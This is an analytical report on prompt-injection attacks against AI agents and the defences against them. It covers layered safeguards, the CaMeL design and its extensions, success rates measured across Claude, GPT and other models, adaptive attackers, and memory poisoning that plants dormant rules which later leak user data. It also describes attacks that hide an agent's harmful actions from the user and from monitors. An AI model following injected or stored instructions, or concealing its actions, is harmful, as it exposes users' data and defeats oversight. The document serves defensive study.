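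OpenAI looks for attacks it has not yet found by training a second model as an attacker. This model proposes an injection, and a simulator runs the browser agent against it and returns the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to improve the injection over several rounds. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that succeeded and releases a new checkpoint. Outsiders don't see the agent's reasoning, so the attacker's access to it should help the company find weaknesses first. The attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. Anthropic, however, wrote that human researchers consistently found more creative attacks than automated systems did.

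More attacks don't necessarily make better training material. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research from November in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may contain the same attack many times, so a company could count thousands of successful attacks while missing most of the ways an agent can be hijacked.

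Anthropic's second layer is a set of classifiers that scan all untrusted content entering Claude's context for signs such as hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons. When a classifier flags something, the system changes how Claude behaves. Anthropic tested these layers with an attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, 8.0% of attacks succeeded with no safeguards around the model, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Anthropic still called a 1% success rate a "meaningful risk".

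Layers help most when they fail on different attacks. If a model resists 90% of attacks and a classifier catches 90%, only 1% get through, provided their failures are independent. But an email that reads like ordinary business may get past both. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people with plausible lies. Filters usually miss these attacks because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI reached much the same conclusion about filters as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian.

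Monitoring can catch some of what the other layers miss. David C recommends recording the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Attackers usually need to refine an attack, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal the attack before it succeeds. OpenAI says it can feed techniques seen in real attacks back into its automated attacker. Although monitoring can't undo a theft, it can stop the attacker from repeating it on thousands of other users.

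### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Companies that rely on training also limit what their agents can do. The oldest method is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. OpenAI advises people to keep its browser agent logged out of their accounts when the task allows it, and to give it narrow instructions.

David C recommends a stricter rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't send email from the user's account, so under this rule an agent that has just read a stranger's email couldn't either. The rule would block much of the theft described earlier, but it would also stop an assistant from accepting an invitation it had just read.

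OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The employer knows that some customers will lie, so separate software limits how much the worker can pay out. A customer may deceive the worker but can't change the limit. In ChatGPT, a safeguard called Safe Url detects when information from the conversation is about to go to a third party. It either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way.

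Human approval has its own weaknesses. The user has to see what the agent is about to do, which wasn't possible in some of Invariant Labs' tests. The user also has to keep paying attention, and someone who has approved 50 harmless actions in a morning may approve the 51st without reading it.

Some designs go further and give up on general-purpose agents. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by 11 researchers from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft. The researchers describe several ways to restrict agents so that they can't carry out arbitrary tasks, and consider the added security worth the loss of usefulness.

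### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) how CaMeL extends his earlier Dual LLM pattern. Both designs use a privileged model that plans the work without ever receiving untrusted text, and a quarantined model that processes untrusted text but has no tools.

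Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model receives only this request. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has the quarantined model extract the name and address, then fetches the document and sends it. An injection hidden in the notes can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model never reads the notes.

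The Dual LLM pattern could not stop the injection from making the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. If that happened, the program would run as planned but send the document to the wrong person.

CaMeL's defence is a custom interpreter that runs the program and tags every value with information such as where it came from and who may read it. These tags, called capabilities, carry over to any value derived from a tagged one, so an address extracted from the notes is tagged as coming from them. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. A policy for email might allow messages only to addresses the user already trusts and require approval for any others. Ordinary code makes this check, so injected text can't override it.

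Researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in simulated office, banking, travel and messaging software. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) report a completion rate of 67%. They attribute many of the failures to CaMeL treating all untrusted input as equally risky. Unprotected agents fail some tasks too, so the completion rate alone doesn't show how many tasks fail because of the protection.

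*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with and without CaMeL, in teams where one agent delegates work to others. On 112 multi-step professional tasks, adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop averaged 13.4 points. The researchers set no security policies, so these losses come from planning everything in advance. Policies and requests for approval could lower success rates further.

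They also adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each model. CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, but nearly all of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark, since other researchers have found attacks that work on every leading model they tested. The case for using CaMeL with the strongest models therefore depends mainly on attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain.

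### Objections to CaMeL and later work

CaMeL's designers say it doesn't fully solve prompt injection. Willison notes that users have to write and maintain the security policies, and that frequent approval requests can wear them down. He had worked on application security for two decades and still found such policies hard to get right.

Tallam and Miller add several objections:

- CaMeL trusts the user's request, so a user who is tricked into pasting an attacker's text gives it straight to the planning model.
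- CaMeL checks tool calls but not the final response. A summary of a malicious document could repeat its instructions to the user, who might follow them.
- Information can leak through side channels. If a program contacts a website a number of times that depends on a secret number, the site's owner can learn the secret by counting the visits.
- A second model adds cost and delay, especially when it has to read many documents.

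Tallam and Miller propose sorting actions by risk to reduce the number of approvals. Reading a calendar would need only a basic check, moving a file might need a quick confirmation, and sending money would need full checks and approval by more than one method.

Sorting actions by risk doesn't help when the right action depends on what the agent finds. If a manager's email lists jobs to do, a planner that can't read the email can't plan the jobs. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian similarly object that isolating agents from outside content would block the travel refund even if the approval were genuine.

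Agents that operate a computer through its screen have this difficulty at almost every step, because they normally look at the screen before each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program with branches for everything that might appear. The programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic computer tasks.

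An attacker still can't add a step to such a program but may be able to influence which branch it takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. For example, a planner might include a step for closing cookie notices, and the system could then click an advertisement disguised as one. Policies offer little protection because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and having a second model check the result. Both checks can fail, so the system can again only make this kind of attack unlikely to succeed.

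Teams of agents create another gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team in which every agent used CaMeL, then hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. The coordinating agent correctly treated the database's contents as untrusted, but included them in a message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as a trusted request and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by giving agents one channel for instructions and another for data, and having the interpreter keep untrusted text out of the instruction channel. No attack in their benchmark then succeeded. The fix lowered the agents' success rate on the professional tasks by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

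CaMeL checks its policies only when the program calls a tool, after earlier steps have run. *CaMeLoT* (2026) extends it with temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events, so that software can verify a plan before it starts.

### Where the two views part

The first disagreement is about whether rare successful attacks are acceptable when attackers can try again. Willison argues that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker's job is to find the remaining 1%. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 1%, that is about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. If p is cut to 0.1%, attackers need about ten times as many attempts to reach the same chances.

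Real attempts aren't independent. Later attempts are more likely to work if attackers learn from failures, and less likely if defenders block a suspicious sender or retrain the model. People who hold the second view expect defenders to learn faster. They can also point out that attackers have limited budgets, and that an attack needing hundreds of attempts may cost more than it earns.

The comparison with fraud works best when losses are small and reversible. A bank can cap a payment, cancel it or refund the customer, but nobody can recall a medical record or trade secret once it has leaked. A 1% attack success rate might therefore be tolerable for an agent that orders groceries under a spending limit but far too high for one with access to a hospital's files.

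The second disagreement is about how much containment reduces usefulness. The losses above range from about 13 percentage points for strong models on professional tasks to at least 43% of leading models' performance on computer use. A company may accept the smaller loss but not the larger, and users may turn off a protection that often gets in their way. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the loss tended to shrink as models became more capable, which favours containment. But people will give more capable agents longer and more open-ended work, where the next step more often depends on something the agent has just read.

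## How often attacks succeed against current models

The most detailed public figures on how often attacks succeed come from system cards, the reports on abilities and safety that companies publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports success rates from 0% to 85.7%, depending on the kind of work, the attacker's skill and number of attempts, and the safeguards around the model.

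### How testers count successes

A typical test consists of scenarios, each with a task for the agent and a harmful goal for the attacker. Testers can report the share of all attempts that succeeded, or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts in each of 100 scenarios and succeeds twice in each of five scenarios. The success rate is 1% of attempts but 5% of scenarios. More attempts can raise the share of scenarios but can't lower it, so it means little unless the tester also gives the number of attempts.

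The choice of attacker matters at least as much. For coding and computer use, Anthropic uses Shade, a tool from the security company Gray Swan. Shade searches for attacks, improves them through reinforcement learning and uses ideas from human testers. It gets 200 attempts at each scenario. Real attacks are usually harder, because attackers can't practise on the exact system they want to attack and repeated attempts may give them away.

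In the computer-use test, the model operates a computer through its screen. No attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in an early version of this test when it used extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons at length before acting. Anthropic and Gray Swan therefore developed a stronger attacker. The old attacker achieved 7.1% of its goals within 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in its standard mode, and the new one achieved 85.7%.

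Changes to a benchmark can have a similar effect. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported a 63% failure rate for that model within 100 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark. In February 2026, Anthropic reported a rate of 16.5% within 100 attempts for the same model on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, after Anthropic and Gray Swan had corrected grading errors. Anthropic had also stopped reporting attacks typed by the user, so the corrections may not explain the whole difference.

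### Claude's results during 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, compares the model with Opus 4.8, which came out in May. The table also includes the February results for Opus 4.6 in computer use. All three models used extended thinking. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario in computer use and coding, and ten in the browser.

| Setting and model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
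|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% | 9.7% | 57.1% |
| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |
| Computer use, Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Coding, Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Browser, Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Browser, Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

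Opus 5 resisted attacks much better than Opus 4.8 in all three settings. The longer trend is clearest in computer use, because Anthropic said in February that it would keep using the stronger attacker. But Gray Swan may have improved Shade since then, in which case the progress is greater than the table shows.

In coding, the trend before Opus 4.8 is less clear. No attack succeeded against Opus 4.6 in February, even with 200 attempts and no safeguards, yet Opus 4.8 failed in more than half of the scenarios. Either the newer model was weaker or the attacker had become stronger. Anthropic's figures don't show which, because the July comparison did not include Opus 4.6.

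The browser figures before Opus 4.8 come from a different test, in which attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in 0.29% of attempts and 2.06% of 389 scenarios. The newer test uses attacks by professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, in 129 environments chosen so that the model always sees the attack. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 50.7% of attempts in the newer test. Since Sonnet 4.6 belongs to the same generation as Opus 4.6, the jump to 31.5% for Opus 4.8 probably reflects a harder test rather than a worse model.

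The safeguards also differ between settings. In coding and computer use, Anthropic added probes, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. In the browser, it used auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. For Opus 4.8, the probes made a modest difference in computer use, and with auto mode, one of 1,290 browser attempts succeeded. VentureBeat gives a higher rate with safeguards, 0.5%, from the model's May system card. The July figure of one in 1,290 apparently reflects a different set of safeguards.

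A stricter filter also blocks more legitimate work. In February Anthropic replaced its browser safeguards with new ones that produced one-fifteenth as many false alarms in real use. Attackers succeeded in three of the 389 scenarios against Opus 4.6 with the new safeguards, compared with one under the old ones. That difference could be due to chance, and many users would accept it in exchange for fewer interruptions.

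More capable models aren't always more resistant. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 29.7% of browser attempts against Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models in July. They succeeded in 0.93% of attempts against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, which was lower than Opus 5's rate. Anthropic ran the test in Claude Cowork, a product it always runs with at least the probes. The rates without safeguards therefore matter more to developers who build their own agents and may not add equivalent protection.

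In September, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) described the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, it performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported. But Anthropic also warned that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. These may include pasted text in user messages, which Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, lists among the areas where the model behaves differently from Opus 5. When a user copies a stranger's email into a chat, the stranger's words are labelled as the user's, so the model has less reason to distrust them.

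Opus 5's results can't be assumed to apply to Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Those safeguards are meant to stop people from misusing the model, so they are not evidence that it resists injected text. Mythos 5's weak browser result is a good reason to judge its successor only on its own tests.

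### Repeated attempts at the same task

In computer use without safeguards, 17.8% of attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded, and the attacker achieved 78.6% of its goals within 200 attempts at each. If attempts were independent, the chance of 200 failures in a row would be 0.822²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁷, and the attacker would have achieved practically every goal. The outcomes of attempts on the same goal must therefore be correlated.

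The likely reason is that some goals are much harder than others, which the average success rate hides. If attacks work 20% of the time on half of the goals and never on the other half, the average is 10%, but even 200 attempts per goal will achieve only half of the goals.

The percentages for Opus 4.6 fit a test with 14 goals, since 11 of 14 is 78.6%, and the July test had 14 scenarios. If three goals were out of reach and the other 11 were equally easy, each attempt on one of the 11 would succeed about 23% of the time (17.8% × 14/11). An attacker would usually achieve any of those 11 within a few attempts. With safeguards, the attacker achieved eight of the 14 goals, and the same calculation gives about 17% per attempt on those eight. On this reading, the safeguards put three more goals out of reach but only slightly lowered the success rate on the remaining eight.

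The pattern is more extreme for Opus 5. In computer use without safeguards, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts succeeded, or about 15, all in one of the 14 scenarios. Each scenario was attempted 200 times, so the success rate in that one was about 7.5%. If every attempt had carried the same independent 0.54% chance, about nine scenarios would have had at least one success. At the 7.5% rate, an attacker with ten independent attempts would have a 54% chance of succeeding at least once.

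The average rate is therefore a poor guide to any particular user's risk. Someone whose work resembles the vulnerable scenario faces a much higher risk than 0.54%, and most other users face a lower one. A company choosing an agent would learn more from which kinds of task failed, and why, than from a more precise average.

### No successes in 129 browser scenarios

With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 browser scenarios. If a share p of all scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would contain no vulnerable ones with probability (1 − p)¹²⁹, which equals 5% when p is about 2.3%. At 95% confidence, the result is therefore compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about one scenario in 43.

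The true rate could be much lower than that limit. But if one scenario in 1,000 were vulnerable, a test of this size would still find nothing 88% of the time, so it can't distinguish a rate of 0.1% from zero, a difference that matters for a browser agent with millions of users.

The attacker made ten attempts in each scenario, but counting all 1,290 attempts separately to get a limit of 3/1,290, or 0.23%, would be wrong because attempts within a scenario are correlated. Testing the model both with and without extended thinking doesn't double the sample either, since the scenarios were the same. The 2.3% limit applies only to an attacker with ten attempts per scenario, not to one with 1,000.

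The calculation also assumes that the 129 scenarios are a random sample of those that users meet, but Anthropic selected environments with high-quality attacks that the model was sure to see. Most web pages contain no attack, so an ordinary browsing session should be much safer than the test. But attackers will look for situations that the testers didn't think of. A flaw in the surrounding software, such as the one that allowed forged clicks in Claude for Chrome, may also let an attack succeed without fooling the model.

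The results for other models provide more evidence about auto mode. Without safeguards, only about 48 of the 1,290 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, so auto mode had few dangerous attacks to stop. Against Mythos 5, about 383 attempts across 71 scenarios succeeded without safeguards, and none succeeded with auto mode. Auto mode therefore seems to work well against this set of attacks, but attacks designed to get past it by someone who knew how it works would be a harder test.

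### Comparisons between companies

Companies usually report results on their own tests, which makes it hard to compare their models. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 had one section on prompt injection, which covered known attacks against connectors. OpenAI gave a robustness score, where higher is better. Subtracting that score from 100% gives a failure rate, but it can't be compared with Anthropic's because the two companies' tests used different tasks and attackers.

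A shared benchmark avoids some of these problems. *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian and colleagues, March 2026) describes a large public competition in which participants had to make an agent take a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. They found attacks that worked on every model. Concealment makes an attack more dangerous because a user who receives a normal-looking reply has no reason to check what the agent did. For the same reason, incident reports from users will miss some successful attacks.

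Gray Swan then built the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark with AI companies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Competitors attacked models in 28 new scenarios that involved coding, computer use and other tools. Their goals included stealing private data, destroying data and making unauthorised payments. After removing duplicates, the organisers kept 1,130 attacks that worked on several models. Anthropic published these results in July 2026:

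| Model | Chance of at least one success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 43.9% |

A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol, so one attempt on Sol was more likely to succeed than 15 on Opus 5. Attempts on Sol were also correlated. If they had been independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would have been 38%, rather than the 20.0% in the table.

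Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have added some safeguards. Those would have favoured the other companies' models, so this difference can't explain Claude's lead. But Anthropic helped develop the benchmark and published the comparison itself, so the ranking would be more convincing if an outside group repeated the tests.

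Anthropic acknowledges that the results for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro are not comparable. Competitors created attacks by testing them directly on that model, so the collection contains many that work on it. The comparison also came too early to include OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and did not cover Google's Gemini 4. Both models may have different weaknesses from their predecessors, and Claude's lead may have changed.

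Anthropic adopted this benchmark because recent Claude models had scored at or near the maximum on the older Agent Red Teaming benchmark. Gray Swan had kept that benchmark's scenarios secret, which prevented developers from training on them. In February, attacks on Opus 4.6 had succeeded within 100 attempts 21.7% of the time with extended thinking and 14.8% without it, although extended thinking had made earlier models more resistant. Because of the secrecy, Anthropic couldn't see the scenarios or the model's responses to find out why.

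### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A fixed set of attacks can make a defence look better than it is. Nasr and colleagues showed this in *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 study of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The defences included special instructions to the model, extra training and input filters. Most of their designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but had tested them against fixed lists of attacks or weak automated attackers.

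Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence. They used four general methods, which were gradient-based search, reinforcement learning, random search and attacks devised by people. Gradients indicate how small changes to a model's input affect its output. The attacks broke all 12 defences, most with success rates above 90%. The designers had published low rates, but they had measured them against attackers who made no serious effort to get around the defence.

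This criticism applies to some of the 2026 figures more than others. The Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks that people developed against older models, so a new model could do well partly because nobody had attacked it specifically. Shade does adapt, but for the coding test Gray Swan optimised it against earlier models and then used it on Opus 5. An attacker who practises on Opus 5 itself may therefore succeed more often than the 0.56% measured in coding. Anthropic says the attacker in the computer-use test was optimised directly on the test scenarios, which makes the improvement there more impressive.

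A large set of attacks may also contain few distinct ideas, which is a problem both for tests and for training like that in the November research Zorz reported. Gray Swan removes duplicates, which helps, but attacks with different wording can still rely on the same weakness. It would be more useful to count the distinct weaknesses a test covers, but there is no agreed way to do that.

Several of the most quoted results come from models that have since been replaced by newer ones. The 78.6% for Opus 4.6 in computer use and the 31.5% for Opus 4.8 in a browser no longer describe Anthropic's current Opus models. The rates in *The Attacker Moves Second* come from systems of 2025 or earlier. All of these figures probably overstate how easily an attacker could hijack a leading model today, but companies that still run the older models face the same risk as before.

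The case for adaptive testing still holds. In previous system cards, Anthropic reported results from a live bug bounty in which participants attacked its latest model directly. It was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it published the July figures, so those figures do not include attacks by people paid to find that model's particular weaknesses.

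## Injected text that outlasts a conversation

Most tests of prompt injection stop when the agent finishes its task. They would miss an injection that did no harm at first but left a false fact or a new rule in the agent's stored memory, which could influence the agent's work weeks later. Some experimental systems also adjust a small set of weights during a conversation, so a user's earlier messages change the model that answers the later ones.

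### How stored memory works

The software around a model has to supply any memory of earlier conversations. Atkins, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Those Aren't Your Memories, They're Somebody Else's*, divide this job into remembering (saving some text), recalling (later picking out the saved text that seems relevant) and integrating (adding that text to the model's context).

ChatGPT has two kinds of memory, according to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*. Saved memories are details the user has asked it to keep, such as a name or a dietary preference. ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, so someone who once mentioned liking Thai food may get a Thai suggestion for lunch. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* says that since April 2025 this second kind has covered all of a user's past conversations. A background process called "dreaming" picks out what seems useful,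 as Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* explains, so the user chooses only part of what ChatGPT remembers.

An assistant's memory can hold instructions as well as facts. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Manipulating AI Summarization Features* (2026) quotes a description of assistants' memories that includes custom rules, such as always responding formally, along with key contacts and recurring tasks.

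Agents that run on a user's computer often keep their memory in ordinary text files. OpenClaw, a long-running personal agent, has separate files for long-term memory, the user's profile, the agent's instructions and its tool-use habits. Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex load a file of project instructions at the start of every session and open other files if they seem relevant. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent decides what to record, revise or remove based on its current context, and its edits then become part of later contexts.

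### Why a saved instruction keeps working

When an agent reads an email, the model receives the text with a label marking it as tool output. But if the agent copies a rule from the email into its memory, the rule comes back later as one of the agent's own notes, often with nothing to show that a stranger wrote it. The note can also outlast its source. OpenAI warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory made from it. Users who want ChatGPT to forget something may also have to check archived chats, files and connected apps.

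Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, compare prompt injection to cross-site scripting, an attack that makes a website run an attacker's code in a visitor's browser. Ordinary indirect injection resembles the "reflected" version, in which the code is part of the visitor's own request, typically because the visitor followed a malicious link. An injection saved in memory resembles the "stored" version, in which the website saves the code and sends it to later visitors.

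The delay can also hide the attack. In May 2026, Piet, Das and colleagues studied planted memories that stay dormant until the user brings up a sensitive subject such as finance, health or identity. The agent then sends personal data to the attacker. Someone who checked the agent's behaviour just after it read the malicious email would find nothing wrong.

Researchers knew about the basic weakness before agents became common. Atkins and colleagues tested BlenderBot 2, a Facebook chatbot with long-term memory. A separate model read each message and either wrote a short summary to save or saved nothing. It had learned in training to favour personal remarks, and it saved something from only 5.27% of 7,178 statements about COVID-19. When the same statements followed a personal remark, it saved something 93.22% of the time.

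The researchers then paired 15 false claims with ten personal remarks, and BlenderBot 2 saved the false claim in 114 of the 150 combinations. Across 12,890 test conversations, the chatbot was 328% more likely to state a false claim as fact if the claim was in its memory. The attacker needed brief access to the victim's chatbot, but wouldn't need it to attack an agent that reads email.

### Success rates in recent tests

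*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, September 2026) tested attacks on the memories of OpenClaw and Claude Code. Both agents ran on DeepSeek and Qwen models, so the results for Claude Code don't show how Claude would behave. In each test, the user asked the agent to answer a quiz question from a text, image or PDF that also contained an attacker's rule. In a new session, the user asked for an ordinary task, such as creating a calendar event, and the researchers checked whether the agent followed the rule and leaked information.

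OpenClaw saved the rule in 73.7% of tests and Claude Code in 66.9%. In later sessions, OpenClaw followed the rule 55.5% of the time and Claude Code 81.7%. Claude Code followed the rule at a higher rate than it saved it, so the later sessions must have started with the rule already in memory. If so, the chance that a malicious document would eventually cause a leak is the product of the two rates, roughly 41% for OpenClaw and 55% for Claude Code.

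With Qwen3-Max, one of the models, Claude Code leaked information in 6.4% of tests during the session in which it read the rule, but in 70.0% of tests in a later session. The later tests started with a poisoned memory, which made leaks more likely, but that can't explain so large a gap. Testing only the first session would have made this combination look fairly safe.

The agents also saved the rule more often from plain texts (91–99%) than from images (48–55%). Huang and colleagues suggest that an agent is more likely to treat the contents of an image or PDF as untrusted because it needs a tool to open the file, while plain text can go straight into its context. Anthropic's warning about text that users paste into Claude Opus 5.5 concerns the same weakness.

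The researchers tested whether a poisoned memory fades by giving agents running on a single DeepSeek model up to five harmless tasks before the one that should trigger the rule. The average success rate fell from 90% to 77% in Claude Code and from 71% to 57% in OpenClaw. Huang and colleagues see no general decay, since some rates rose and fell along the way, but all eight combinations of agent and task ended lower than they began. Two fell sharply, from 87% to 50% and from 37% to 10%. The other six lost between one and five successes out of what appear to be 30 trials, and the smallest drops could easily be chance. The test also covered at most five intervening tasks, while a poisoned memory may last for months.

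In the calendar tests, a written reminder not to save rules from outside sources without the user's consent worked well for images and PDFs, from which the agents saved at most 7% of the rules. It worked less well for plain text, from which Claude Code still saved 84% and OpenClaw 67%. The reminder also included an instruction to ask before disclosing information because of a stored rule, but this had almost no effect, and both agents still followed stored rules about 97% of the time. A defence is therefore much more likely to work when the agent is about to save something than when it later reads it.

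An attack that Zhang and colleagues published in July 2026 needs only one email. An attempt counted as successful if the agent saved a false memory, did not reveal this to the user, and acted on the memory in a later session. When the agent checked the inbox on a schedule, with no user present, the attack succeeded in 87.5% of 56 cases against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% against agents built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK and Sonnet 4.6. When the user had asked the agent to check, the rates were 75.0% and 48.2%.

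Simple handwritten attacks never succeeded against either model, so the high success rates depend on an attacker who can prepare carefully. The rates are also higher than they would be for arbitrary false memories, because Zhang and colleagues kept only the 108 of 200 candidate cases in which inserting the false memory directly changed the behaviour of OpenClaw with GPT-5.4.

Existing defences did poorly. A detector that inspected each email missed 92% of the malicious ones, and a monitor that reviewed the agent's actions missed 93% of the attacks on OpenClaw and 40% of those on the Claude agents. Asking the agent to report what it had checked and done helped most. The attack success rate then fell to 1.8% for OpenClaw and 23.2% for the Claude agents, but OpenClaw still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases. The report mainly exposed the attack, so the user still had to read it and delete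 the memory.

Gadgil and colleagues, also writing in July, found it difficult to use outside content to make Claude Code or Codex overwrite their memory files. This seems to contradict the other two studies, but Gadgil and colleagues tried such attacks only in an early exploration, and Zhang and colleagues' simple attacks also failed. Agents may also protect the files that hold a user's instructions more than they protect their own notes.

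In their main experiment, Gadgil and colleagues put harmful rules directly into the files, as might happen if a user copied someone else's configuration. They ran ten trials of each combination of model and goal. Claude Opus 4.7 never wrote code that exposed the user's private key, but in nine trials it installed an outdated software package with known security holes. GPT-5.5 also never exposed the key, but it installed the package in eight trials and recommended a planted credit card in all ten. The models seem to resist plainly malicious rules better than ones that could pass for a project's requirements or a user's preference. The comparison isn't exact, because each rule was in a different file.

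A model can refuse to follow an injected rule and still leave it in the memory file. When the researchers repeated the private-key test over several sessions, Opus 4.7 refused every time but left the rule in place in all ten trials. In the credit card test, it recommended deleting the rule and asked the user for permission. That is reasonable caution about editing someone's files, but a weaker model might load the same file the next day. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 usually deleted the private-key rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 copied the harmful code into the project in 60% of first sessions and 100% of second ones, apparently because code from the first session made the rule look like normal practice. Deleting the rule from memory would then no longer have removed the harmful code from the project.

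Newer models have a similar problem. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura and Güler, October 2026) tested malicious memory files on Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and on OpenCode, another coding agent, with two open-weight models. Some agents identified the file as an attack and still wrote vulnerable code. Claude Code mentioned the file in about two-thirds of its final messages. OpenCode mentioned it almost exclusively in its reasoning, which is separate from the final message the developer reads.

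### Attempts outside the laboratory

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were trying to plant recommendations in assistants' memories through "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking one of these buttons opens an assistant with a prompt already filled in. Besides asking for a summary, the prompts told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. Free tools made the technique easy to copy.

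The companies were advertising, not stealing data, but Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* points out that the stored entries can affect later advice on topics such as health and finance. The prompt reaches the assistant as if the user had written it, so role labels offer no protection. Microsoft's figures count attempts and don't show how many memories changed.

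There is also some evidence of more harmful attacks. Gadgil and colleagues cite a report by the security company Snyk that malicious add-ons on ClawHub, a public registry, altered agents' memory files to make their effects last. They also describe a Cisco demonstration in which a malicious software package changed Claude Code's memory for all of a user's projects. Anthropic has since blocked that route.

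A poisoned memory normally affects only the person or organisation whose assistant reads it, but shared files can spread the effect further. Someone who gets a change accepted into a project's memory file can influence the agent of every developer who works on that project, and people also publish such files for strangers to copy. The memory could affect users who don't load the file only through later training. According to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, the company may train on chats and saved memories if the user has left the relevant setting on.

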